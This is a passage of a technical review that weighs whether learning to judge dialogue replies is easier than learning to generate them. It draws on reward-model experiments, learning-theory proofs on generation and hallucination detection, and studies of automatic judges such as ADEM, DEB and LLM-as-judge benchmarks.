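Their preferred explanation is that the reward model has a simpler function to learn. A model that judges routes through a maze has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a model that produces routes has to learn which way to turn at every point. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple function, even when they are large enough to represent a complicated one. The second stage then only has to search among generators that are optimal for some simple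 reward model, which is a much smaller set than all possible generators.

This explanation is compatible with the conversions between judges and generators in the previous section. Adding up log-probabilities turns a generator into a judge, but turning a judge into a generator requires a difficult search. A judge built from word probabilities is also no simpler than a generator, since each probability has to reflect how well the answer could continue from that word. In the experiments, reward models with a separate output for the score predicted unseen preferences better than those built from word probabilities.

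Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of N summaries about as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. But noisy preference labels could also explain the result, by limiting what a larger reward model can learn.

#### Removing the gap

If this explanation is right, the two-stage method should lose its advantage when judging is no simpler than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

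They first made generation simpler by asking for summaries of only two words. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

They then made judging more complicated by replacing the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human reference. A judge needs the reference for every post to calculate this score. A generator with the same references could copy them, so both tasks require the same information. The two-stage method brought no improvement, but another round of direct training raised the score slightly, so the models hadn't already reached the maximum.

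These results are good evidence because the prediction could easily have failed. The two-word test is the weaker of the two, since 25 two-word summaries of the same post may be nearly identical, which would leave the reward model few differences to learn from. Another weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the summaries for that test, ranked them and judged the outcome. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

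None of the experiments used dialogue. If the result carries over, long replies should be much easier to learn to judge than to generate, but replies such as "Yes" or "Sounds good" should not. That fits the exception Leike and colleagues made for yes-or-no questions. The result also concerns only the data needed for this last stage of training. The judge and the generator started from the same language model, which had already learned to summarise, so the experiments don't show that judging requires less understanding.

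### A lower bound on a generator's errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that generating valid answers is harder than recognising them. They divide the plausible replies to each prompt into valid replies and errors, and assume the training data contain only valid replies. They then define a test where the task is to identify the valid replies in a mix: half come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

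Any language model can take this test. It accepts a reply if the probability it gives that reply is greater than 1/K, where K is the smallest number of errors for any prompt, and otherwise rejects it. For every model and every training distribution that contains only valid replies,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − k/K − δ

The terms are as follows:

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
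- err_iiv is the share of replies in the test that it classifies wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- k is the largest number of valid replies for any prompt.
- δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of prompt-reply pairs above the threshold, p̂(A) is how often the model produces them and p(A) is how often the training distribution does.

The last term measures one kind of miscalibration. Ordinary training to predict text tends to keep it small, because if it were large, the model could fit the data better by scaling these probabilities up or down.

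Suppose a model has to answer questions about birthdays with a date, so that each question has one valid answer and 364 errors. It knows the answer to 80% of the questions and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. Each guess has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. For people whose birthday it doesn't know, the model therefore rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the test and none of the other half, so err_iiv is 0.1. Here δ is zero, because the model and the data both produce replies above the threshold 80% of the time. The bound is

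2 × 0.1 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's true error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, just above the bound.

The proof has separate cases for replies above and below the threshold. An error above the threshold makes up more than 1/K of the model's replies to its prompt but at most 1/(2K) of the test for that prompt, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the model's mistakes in the test are valid replies that it rejects. If the model is well calibrated, it generates replies from below the threshold about as often as the training distribution does. At most k of these replies to any prompt are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/K, so they make up at most k/K of the model's replies to that prompt, and the rest of its replies from below the threshold are errors.

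The theorem shows that a well-calibrated model that rarely generates errors must also do well in the test, provided that errors greatly outnumber valid replies. Under these conditions, judging is no harder than generating, but it could be just as hard. The factor of two doesn't mean that generating is twice as hard. In the birthday example, the model fails at both tasks for the same people and for the same reason. Its error rate is lower in the test because half of the test consists of wrong dates, and the model rejects every date.

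#### Random errors and convincing ones

A judge that checks a generator's work has to assess the errors the generator makes, not random ones. Suppose a model gives one wrong date a probability of 60% and the right date 30%, and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other 363 dates. Only the first two dates are above the threshold, so the model accepts both and rejects the rest. If wrong dates are chosen at random, it accepts one in 364 of them, or 0.3%. But when the model generates the dates itself, it gives a wrong date 70% of the time and the wrong date it accepts 60% of the time, so it accepts 86% of its own errors (60/70).

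If every question were like this, the theorem would still hold, but the bound would be −0.1 for a model that is wrong 70% of the time. An almost perfect result on random errors is therefore little evidence of how well a judge will catch its own generator's mistakes.

The conclusion is even weaker for open conversation. Suppose a question about what to do tonight has 1,000 plausible replies, of which 600 are valid and 400 are errors. Then k/K is 1.5, and the bound is below zero for any model. Because k and K are extremes over all prompts, one prompt with many good replies can make the bound useless for all the others.

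The theorem also treats every valid reply as equally good. "I don't know" counts as valid, so a chatbot that always gives this answer makes no errors, even though it would be poor at conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores degrees of error and context missing from the prompt. They add that the training that later turns a language model into a chatbot may harm its calibration. For dialogue, then, the theorem is useful mainly for factual questions with few right answers, and it can't help to choose between two acceptable replies.

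### Comparing two replies

Choosing between two replies may be easier than giving either one a score. The standard model of such choices, which Swamy and colleagues use, is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If r is 4 for one reply and 3 for the other, the probability is σ(1), or about 0.73. A judge that scores both replies two points too high will give them 6 and 5, but the difference is still 1, so the probability doesn't change. To compare replies, a judge therefore doesn't need to learn what deserves a 4 in a particular conversation.

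How much this helps depends on the judge's errors. Suppose its scores contain an error with standard deviation b that is the same for every reply in a conversation, and an independent error with standard deviation e for each reply. The error in a single score then has a standard deviation of √(b² + e²). For the difference between two scores it is √2 · e, which is smaller only if b is greater than e:

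| Shared error (b) | Separate error (e) | Error in one score | Error in the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Comparing replies helps a judge whose standards vary from one conversation to another, but it doesn't help a judge that often misreads individual replies. Comparing is also difficult when the replies are close in quality, because even a small error can change which one the judge prefers.

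Comparisons can also represent preferences that scores cannot. Suppose one person ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Most of them prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can match these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Swamy and colleagues point out that differences between raters often produce such cycles, and suggest that judges which compare two answers directly might do better. But a comparison doesn't show whether either reply is good, so a developer can use it to choose between two versions of a chatbot but not to decide whether the better one is ready for release.

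The experiments by Swamy and colleagues don't test whether comparing replies is easier than scoring them, because all their reward models learned from comparisons. The study by Han and Kim doesn't test this either, because its judges only compared replies. However, some of those judges agreed only weakly with human votes, which shows that comparing can be hard. A direct test would have the same judges both score and compare the same replies, and check the results against those of people who had done both.

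## The case that judging can be harder

The argument that a generator needs only one good reply, while a judge must assess every reply, is hard to test on dialogue. But computer scientists have studied simpler tasks in which they can define both jobs exactly. In some, producing correct examples is easy while judging is infeasible or even impossible, and in others the reverse is true.

### Producing samples and computing probabilities

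Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) compared learning to generate with learning to evaluate in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*. A learning program receives samples from an unknown source of random strings of 0s and 1s. It must build either a generator, which produces new strings with nearly the same probabilities as the source, or an evaluator, which takes a string and returns the probability that the source would produce it. "Probability evaluator" would be a clearer name, because it measures how common a string is, not how good it is.

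One of their sources flips a set of hidden coins, each of which shows 0 or 1. Each digit of the output acts as an OR gate on a few of the coins, so it is 1 if at least one of them shows 1. For example, with three coins and two digits, the first digit might depend on coins A and B and the second on B and C.

A learner who sees only the digits can work out this arrangement. The first digit is 0 only when all its coins show 0. This happens a quarter of the time, so the digit must depend on two coins, and the same is true of the second digit. Both digits are 0 one time in eight, so together they depend on three coins and must share one. The learner can now build a perfect generator by flipping three coins and applying the same rule. Kearns and colleagues prove that a method of this kind works for any number of digits and is efficient as long as each digit depends on only a few coins.

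Computing the probability of an output means counting the coin results that produce it. The output 11 comes from the four results in which B shows 1 and the one in which B shows 0 and the other two coins show 1, so its probability is 5/8. With 100 coins there are about 10³⁰ results. Kearns and colleagues prove that the calculation is #P-hard if digits can depend on three or more coins. It is then at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, and counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist.

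More data would not help. Even someone who knows which coins feed which digit has no fast way to compute the probabilities.

Judging is no longer harder if the source changes slightly, so that each digit is 1 when an odd number of its coins show 1. A program can then efficiently learn a model that both generates and judges strings. For example, with three coins and a digit for each pair, the third digit is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Four of the eight possible strings follow this rule, each with probability 1/4, and the other four never occur.

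Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes the opposite case, a class of sources for which a program can efficiently learn a probability evaluator but not a generator. For example, suppose a source sends out random messages of a fixed length, each with its only valid digital signature and the public key for checking it. Every correctly signed message has the same probability and everything else has probability zero, so anyone can compute the probability of a new message by checking its signature with the key. But a program would have to forge signatures to produce new signed messages.

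As Xiao points out in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, comparisons based on single examples can give conflicting evidence, so Xiao compares the tasks over a very broad class of sources. Xiao also defines judging in a way that is closer to taste. The learner hears pieces of music that a listener has labelled as pleasing or not, and must predict that listener's labels for new pieces. Xiao proves that if this task is hard in general, then so is learning to produce new pieces in a composer's style. The proof requires that a program can efficiently simulate the source of the labelled pieces.

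This theorem favours the view that judging is no harder than generating, but it only compares the tasks at their most difficult, where researchers widely believe both are infeasible. Xiao also shows that for some narrower classes, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning to predict the labels can be hard even where learning to produce samples is easy.

The results about probabilities have limited relevance to chatbots. A language model that writes one word at a time already assigns every reply a probability, so it is both a generator and a probability evaluator. Models that reason privately before replying are more like the hidden coins, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same reply, and the reply's probability is a sum over all of them. But the hardness proof concerns exact probabilities, and a judge of dialogue only needs to rank replies sensibly.

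### Learning from correct examples alone

A second group of results concerns what any learner could learn from the examples, regardless of computing time. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) treat this as a game. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings or numbers that count as correct. The learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite, and an opponent secretly picks one of them. The opponent then shows that language's members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member appears eventually. The learner never sees an incorrect example and gets no feedback. It succeeds at generating if, from some point on, everything it produces is correct and hasn't already appeared.

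Suppose the candidates are all the evenly spaced sequences of integers that either start at some number and go up forever or extend forever in both directions. After seeing 5 and 8, the learner can safely produce 11, 14, 17 and so on without knowing which candidate the opponent picked, because every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains these numbers.

Other lists don't have such safe choices, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a more general method. After each example, the learner considers one more candidate from the list and discards any candidate that lacks something the opponent has shown. A remaining candidate qualifies if it lies entirely inside every remaining candidate earlier on the list. The learner produces something from the last candidate that qualifies. Eventually the true language qualifies and stays qualified. Any later candidate that qualifies must lie inside the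 true language, so whatever the learner produces is correct. This works for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning any that can be written as a list.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) set a similar task for a judge in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The judge, which they call a detector, receives the correct statements one by one and can check whether a model would produce a given statement. It must decide whether the model ever produces an incorrect one, and it succeeds if its verdict is correct from some point on.

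In their example, the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the true language is the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 never errs. A model that produces the multiples of 3 does err, because 3 and 9 are odd. A detector can handle this collection by looking at the smallest number so far. Once 2 has appeared, it will assume that the even numbers are correct, and when it checks the second model it will find the 3. (Karbasi and colleagues remark that no detector exists for this collection, but that conflicts with their own condition for when one does.)

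For the evenly spaced sequences, however, no detector can succeed. Suppose a model produces every integer and the opponent shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this continues forever, the true language is the integers from 0 up, and the model errs whenever it produces a negative number. So the detector must at some point decide that the model errs. The opponent then shows −1 and carries on upwards. Now the true language could be the integers from −1 up, so the detector must again decide that the model errs, after which the opponent shows −2. If the opponent keeps doing this, it shows every integer, so the model never errs, but the detector decides infinitely often that it does.

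Kleinberg and Mullainathan use almost the same sequence to review an older result that no learner can identify the true language in this collection. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a collection if and only if a learner could identify the true language from correct examples alone.

One half of the proof is simple, since a learner that has identified the language can check the model's statements against it. For the other half, the learner runs the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that is missing a correct statement, and the detector rules out those that contain an incorrect one. The first candidate on the list to pass both tests is the true language.

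Identification is rarely possible. In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that it requires every language in the collection to have a finite set of telltale members that no narrower language in the collection contains in full. In the example, the set of all integers has no such set, because any finite selection of integers also fits a sequence that starts below them. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), identification fails even for the regular languages, the simple patterns that a machine with fixed memory can recognise.

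A learner given only correct examples can generate from every countable collection of infinite languages, but can detect errors for very few of these collections. This does not contradict the theorem of Kalai and colleagues that a good generator can also recognise valid replies, because that theorem is about average accuracy on random errors, not certainty that there are no errors.

### The need for wrong examples

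Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives incorrect statements labelled as incorrect. The detector only has to check whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled as incorrect so far. If the true language is the integers from −3 up and the model produces every integer, −4 will eventually appear labelled as incorrect, and the detector will find that the model produces it.

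This method doesn't generalise. It catches an error only after somebody has labelled that exact statement, and the proof assumes that every incorrect statement eventually gets a label. A practical judge must also recognise errors that nobody has labelled.

Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) show in *Generation through the lens of learning theory* that judging can be hard even with labels. In one of their examples, every candidate language contains zero, all the negative integers and some finite set of positive integers. A generator can produce −1, −2, −3 and so on without making a mistake. But a judge has to classify the positive numbers too, and these follow no pattern, so labels for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 don't help it classify 1,001. No fixed number of labelled examples can guarantee that the judge will be accurate.

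They also give an example where judging is easier. They divide the positive integers into blocks of increasing size: 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 to 6, and so on. Each language contains one block and either all the even negative numbers or all the odd ones. An opponent can show a generator a whole block of 1,000 numbers without revealing whether the negative numbers are even or odd, so no fixed number of correct examples is always enough. A judge that rejects every number until someone corrects it will make at most two mistakes, because one correction reveals the block and the other reveals whether the negative numbers are even or odd.

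The need for wrong examples is a practical problem for dialogue, because labelled bad replies are scarcer than good conversations. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes a similar imbalance for children, who constantly hear valid sentences but get few examples of invalid ones.

Developers have easier ways to get bad replies, but these have weaknesses. A random remark from another conversation is usually a bad reply, but too obviously bad to teach a judge much about subtler mistakes. A chatbot's own replies are more realistic, but many of them are good, and a judge that learns to reject them all will only be learning to tell human replies from machine ones. Developers could instead treat the chatbot's replies as unlabelled rather than bad, an approach that theorists have studied as positive-and-unlabelled learning, according to *Surprises in Proper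 Positive-Only Learning* (2026).

Conversations also contain some labels of reply quality, because people complain about bad replies. Mehri and Eskenazi's FED metric relied partly on such complaints. If a language model is trained on a lot of conversation, its training data therefore includes some replies labeled as bad, even if nobody collected them for that purpose.

Information other than wrong examples can also help. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues in which the learner also sees the steps by which a machine accepts each correct string. This makes identification possible for much broader collections. The closest equivalent in dialogue would be an explanation of why each reply is acceptable, which a person would also usually have to write.

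### How far the results apply to dialogue

Karbasi and colleagues state that their results carry over to examples drawn at random. This weakens the objection that examples in these games can arrive in the worst possible order, while no real collection of conversations does. They also place no limit on the detector's computing power, so a faster computer wouldn't help.

Karbasi and colleagues' definition of success is further from what developers need. A detector must eventually be right about whether a model *ever* errs, so a model that makes one mistake in a trillion statements counts the same as one that is always wrong. They leave open whether a detector could learn to recognise models that err often. Success "in the limit" also allows the detector to be wrong for any finite length of time, and doesn't require any sign that its verdicts have become reliable. Even the positive result for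 labelled examples therefore doesn't establish how many labels a developer would need.

The game also divides statements into correct and incorrect, whereas replies in conversation can be better or worse. Karbasi and colleagues argue that such unclear cases make detection even harder in practice. That is plausible if the aim is certainty. But a judge of dialogue can be useful even when it is only roughly right, and the theorem doesn't cover such judges.

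The generator has an easier task in the game than a chatbot has in conversation. It can succeed with a narrow range of safe outputs, like a chatbot that always answers "I don't know". In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) examine a more demanding goal, where the generator must eventually be able to produce every correct string it hasn't seen, and no incorrect ones. They prove that a large class of language models, including those that predict one word at a time, can't achieve this goal for most collections. As with detection, the goal becomes achievable for every countable collection if the generator also gets labelled incorrect examples. So generating loses its advantage over judging if the generator must cover the full range of correct outputs.

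A chatbot doesn't need to be able to say everything that would be acceptable, but it does need to respond to what the other person has just said. Neither the basic generation game nor the detection game includes a prompt to respond to. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to show that generation can still succeed when the opponent also supplies a prompt for the generator to complete.

However, prompts can make generation much slower to learn. Li and colleagues construct a case with infinitely many prompts and only two candidate sets of rules. For prompt number 1,000, both sets allow the same 1,000 answers and differ on all the others. A generator trained only on those 1,000 answers can't determine which other answers are valid. Because the number of shared answers grows with the prompt's number, no fixed number of examples per prompt is always enough. Karbasi and colleagues expect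 their results to extend to prompts but leave the proof for later work.

#### Evaluation from finite samples

More recently, in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) ask whether a finite set of test data can show which of two models is closer to the true source. This question is closer to practice than one about certainty in the limit. For dialogue, the true source might be the replies people give.

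The answer depends on how one measures closeness. One way is to apply a test that scores each output between 0 and 1, for example 1 if code is correct and 0 if it isn't, and compare the model's average score with the source's. With a single test or a suitably simple class of tests, one can measure the difference as precisely as one likes, given enough data. If a class of yes-or-no tests is too rich for this, one can still compare two models roughly. If the score favours one model, its true distance from the source is at most three times the other model's, plus a small error.

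Some widely used measures don't allow even a rough comparison. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the source's probability for an output to the model's. Suppose people give a certain reply once in a million conversations and a model gives it a probability of zero. The divergence is then infinite, but a test set of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of not containing that reply. Aiyer and colleagues suggest this helps explain why perplexity, which also depends on logarithms of probabilities, sometimes fails to predict how well a model does on other tasks. But perplexity closely tracked human scores across versions of the chatbot Meena.

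These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because they assume that somebody has already chosen the tests. A developer with a test for good replies could compare two chatbots by averaging each one's scores, but Aiyer and colleagues don't address how to learn such a test. The researchers also measure how closely a model resembles its source, so a chatbot that gave better replies than people do would count as further from the source.

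Their work does show how much depends on rare events. Nobody can confirm from a sample that a chatbot never gives a bad reply, but it is much easier to estimate how often it gives one. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen replies as good or bad, the share of bad ones will usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate.

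## How well automatic judges of dialogue match people

The impossibility theorems don't rule out a judge that is usually right, and experiments can show whether anyone has built one. But if a judge is accurate only because people supplied most of the answer through ratings, reference replies or written criteria, its accuracy is weak evidence of how hard judging is.

### ADEM

The first direct test of the hypothesis was ADEM, a trained scorer that Lowe and colleagues presented in 2017. They took 1,026 Twitter conversations and collected four replies to each: two from retrieval systems, one from a neural network, and one written by a person. Crowd workers rated how appropriate each of the 4,104 replies was, from 1 to 5, with only one rating per reply because of the budget. The kappa for agreement between raters was 0.63.

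The researchers used 2,872 of these replies for training, far too few for a network to learn English from. ADEM's knowledge of language therefore came from conversations without ratings. Its encoder, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), first learned to predict the next remark as part of a chatbot called VHRED. Lowe and colleagues then left the encoder as it was, shortened its vectors to 50 numbers, and scored replies with the formula

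score = (cᵀMy + rᵀNy − α) / β

The vectors c, r and y represent the conversation, the reference reply and the candidate reply, and M and N are 50-by-50 matrices. The first term is large if the candidate fits the conversation, and the second is large if it fits the reference. The constants α and β put the initial scores between 1 and 5. Training adjusts only the 5,000 numbers in M and N, to reduce the squared difference between the score and the human rating.

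These are the correlations with human ratings on 616 test replies:

| Judge | Correlation (Pearson) |
| --- | --- |
| ADEM with conversation and reference | 0.436 |
| ADEM with conversation only | 0.363 |
| ADEM with reference only | 0.360 |
| ADEM with an encoder that had learned to predict hashtags | 0.287 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.120 |
| ADEM before fitting to human ratings | −0.010 |

Before the fitting, ADEM's score measures only how similar the candidate's vector is to the other two, and this similarity did not correlate with the ratings. Learning to generate replies had not by itself produced a judge, or at least not one that such a simple formula could extract. VHRED's own probabilities for the replies might have matched the ratings better.

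Fewer than 3,000 ratings then raised the correlation to 0.436. This suggests that once a generator exists, a judge needs little extra data. It also shows how much the judge owed to the generator, since the hashtag encoder did much worse with the same ratings. (That encoder also had a different design, so its training may not explain the whole gap.)

The version given only the conversation is the fairest test of the hypothesis, because a generator doesn't get a reference reply either. Its scores correlated with the ratings about three times as strongly as those of BLEU-2, which does use the reference. Lowe and colleagues say that comparing a reply with a known good one is "significantly easier than inferring response quality from solely the context". Their results support this only weakly. The reference-only version did slightly better on the 616 replies used for tuning (0.404 against 0.355),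 but the two were level on the test. Using both the conversation and the reference clearly helped.

The best of these correlations accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the ratings. People tended to rate short replies higher, and length alone had a correlation of 0.27 with the ratings. At the system level, ADEM's correlation was 0.954, but there were only four systems to rank.

### ADEM's later record

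A developer would use ADEM on a new chatbot whose replies were not in ADEM's training data. To test this, Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM on replies from three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth. The average correlation fell to 0.130, and for one of the retrieval systems it was 0.027. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because replies from a single source vary less in quality, which lowers any correlation.

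In a 2019 retrospective on the website ML Retrospectives, Lowe disclosed that the team had also tried ADEM on the ratings from the 2016 study and found no correlation between its scores and those ratings. They had expected this for Ubuntu's technical chats but not for Twitter. They attributed the result to differences in how they had collected the two sets of ratings and left it out of the paper, but Lowe now thinks it should have been a warning sign.

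The retrospective also describes a check by a student who wrote 84 replies by hand and averaged ADEM's scores for each type. Short replies averaged 3.5 whether or not they were relevant. Long replies averaged 3.1 if they were relevant and 2.7 if they weren't, while nonsense averaged 2.9. Lowe attributes the higher scores for short replies to the training data, where good replies were usually short because the crowd workers who wrote the human replies were paid little and had no reason to write more than the minimum. The researchers had tried to correct for length, but not successfully enough.

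Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, ran ADEM on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM's mean score was 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34, and the mean was the same when they reversed the word order of every reply. When they used "fantastic! how are you?" as the reply to every conversation, the mean score was 3.18.

The range is narrow partly because squared error heavily penalizes wrong extreme scores, so guessing near the middle is safer. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues give the scoring formula as another reason. With the conversation and reference fixed, the score is a linear function of the reply's vector, so a reply whose vector lies halfway between two others must get the average of their scores. If the judge correctly gives a 5 to both "Sure, let's see the film" and "No, I'd rather stay in", it must also give a 5 to a muddled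 reply whose vector lies halfway between theirs.

ADEM won a best-paper award, but as far as Lowe knew, nobody had ever used it to evaluate a dialogue system. Its failure is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a judge with such a simple formula and only a thousand conversations to learn from could fail even if judging were fairly easy. Lowe still thought a learned judge was feasible, given ratings of many more chatbots and several reference replies for each conversation.

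### Bad replies that sound relevant

Because ratings are expensive, researchers trained many later judges on conversations alone, using the real next remark as a good reply and a random remark as a bad one. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) describe one such judge, DEB, in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. They built it by training BERT, a general language model, on about 650 million real replies from Reddit and as many random ones.

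DailyDialog++ is a dataset for testing automatic judges of dialogue. Annotators wrote five more good replies to each of 19,071 everyday conversations. For each of 11,429 of these conversations, they also wrote five bad replies that borrow words or ideas from it. In one conversation, a speaker says push-ups are a piece of cake and claims to manage 30 a minute. One of the bad replies is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

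The table shows how often DEB correctly told good replies from bad ones. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training after BERT's own | Good against random | Good against misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Reddit | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Reddit, then good and random replies from the dataset | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Reddit, then good, random and misleading replies from the dataset | 88.7% | 92.7% |

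Training on hundreds of millions of Reddit replies made DEB much better at rejecting random replies, but hardly better at rejecting misleading ones. It had learned to tell whether a reply is on topic, which is roughly all the embedding scores of 2016 measured. The large improvement on misleading replies came from training on bad replies that people wrote for that purpose. This fits the theoretical result that a judge needs wrong examples to learn from.

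DEB's score of 92.7% probably overstates what it learned. Misleading replies in the dataset averaged 13.8 words and good ones 10.1, so a judge can tell them apart partly by length and by the borrowed words. Another judge, RUBER-Large, reached 90% on misleading replies after training on them but not on random ones, but its accuracy on random replies fell from 82% to 64%.

DEB's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings on replies from five chatbots, although it was trained without any ratings. This was higher than ADEM's correlation on its own test set. But DEB accepted 60% of good replies after the researchers reversed the order of the words in them.

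Adding references improved the older metrics less than training improved DEB. BLEU-1 distinguished good replies from random ones 61% of the time with one reference and 70% with four.

### Large language models as judges

An LLM judge needs only instructions, without ratings of dialogue or a reference reply. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that this could work. They had six chatbots answer 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On answers to the initial questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time.

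It may seem odd that a machine can agree with people more than they agree among themselves. Suppose each voter sides with the majority with probability q. Two voters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

whereas a judge that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a voter with probability q. If two voters agree 81% of the time, q is about 0.89. So under the assumption that every question is equally contentious, a perfect predictor of majority opinion would have scored 89%. GPT-4 was better than a typical voter at predicting another voter's choice, but not perfect.

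Those percentages leave out ties and every pair of answers on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the researchers swapped their order. Together these made up more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With them included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where chance would give 33%. Agreement was about 70% when the chatbots that wrote the answers were nearly equal in strength and close to 100% when one was far better.

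#### Results from 2025 and 2026

A much less favourable result came from a competition for automatic judges of open conversation. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 120 conversations between students and six chatbots, which the students rated on ten qualities. The organisers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The best entry was the organisers' own baseline, Llama-3-8B with a simple prompt. Its correlation with the students' ratings was 0.377 for overall quality but averaged only 0.168 over the ten qualities.

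Even that average overstates the agreement, because it counts negative correlations as positive. With the signs restored, it is about 0.12. All the entries also rated the chatbot Mistral higher than the students did.

Small size handicapped the models in this test, but the task was also unusually hard because the students were rating how their own conversations had felt, including whether the chatbot seemed to have genuine empathy. A person who only read the transcript might not have predicted those ratings well either.

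Several benchmarks from 2026 used larger models and asked narrower questions. *ConvoDrift* (2026) tracks changes of tone in a conversation, *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) tests programming assistants that talk with a user, and *ToolTurns* (2026) tests assistants that carry out requests with software tools. The table gives each judge's kappa with human annotators, with one of the results from Han and Kim for comparison:

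| What the judge had to decide | Source | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which way the tone changes | *ConvoDrift* | 0.93 |
| Whether the tone changes | *ConvoDrift* | 0.89 |
| How natural the dialogue is | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | 0.70 |
| Whether the assistant completed the task | *ToolTurns* | 0.68 |
| How good the dialogue is on five qualities | *ToolTurns* | 0.53 |
| How coherent the dialogue is | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | 0.51 |
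| Which of two replies is better (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Han and Kim | 0.27 |

Automatic judges agree with people most on specific, observable features and least on general preference. Some of the difference comes from how the human labels were collected. The annotators for *ConvoDrift* followed written guidelines, and the judge had to match their majority vote, which removes much of the noise in individual opinions. Han and Kim's judges had to match single votes by members of the public, who could prefer a reply for any reason.

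Judges again seem to match people better on averages than on individual scores. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, the coherence judge ordered 84% of system pairs as people did, despite its kappa of 0.51, and the naturalness judge agreed with people on every pair. In *MultiTalk* (2026), which covers spoken conversation among several people, the better of two judges had a rank correlation with people of at least 0.84 on every group of criteria. The test had 100 samples from five different models, so the judges may have had large differences in quality to detect.

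The remaining room for improvement depends on how well people agree with each other about the same replies. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label every turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, the LLM judge matched the unanimous label 93% of the time when it had two options, but only 63% of the time on a graded scale. On the other turns, its accuracy fell as human agreement fell. Human disagreement therefore explains many of the judge's apparent errors, but not the 37% of unanimous turns where it gave a different grade.

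Correlation can hide consistent errors in a judge's scores. A judge that adds one point to every human rating correlates perfectly with people but never gives the same score. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses kappa to check whether a judge agrees with people about as much as people agree with each other. Of 54 judges, 23 fell within one standard deviation of the human figure, and some of the others had high correlations.

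In therapy dialogues, LLM judges can agree with experts on which model is best but disagree on its score. In *StoryMI* (2026), both groups rated the dialogues from a LLaMA model highest for psychological depth, but the experts gave them 4.96 out of 5 and the LLM judges 3.84. On some other qualities, the LLM judges gave every model high scores, while the experts saw clear differences between the models. *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for mental-health support, chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet as its judge because the distribution of its scores was closest to that of human ratings.

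#### Planted flaws

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids human disagreement by creating conversations with a known flaw. A language model writes two conversations about the same document, one of which contains a single flaw. For example, the assistant might contradict something it said earlier, forget an instruction or refuse to answer a question that the document answers. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation and identifies both the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. This guards against lucky guesses, which would be right half the time if the judge only had to choose a conversation.

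The strongest and weakest of the 21 judges tested were nearly 1,200 points apart on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On the usual version of that scale, if the weakest judge had an even chance of getting a pair right, the strongest would get it right 99.9% of the time. The weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly. Rewriting the instructions for one mid-ranked judge did not make it competitive for its cost, which suggests that it lacked ability, not just guidance.

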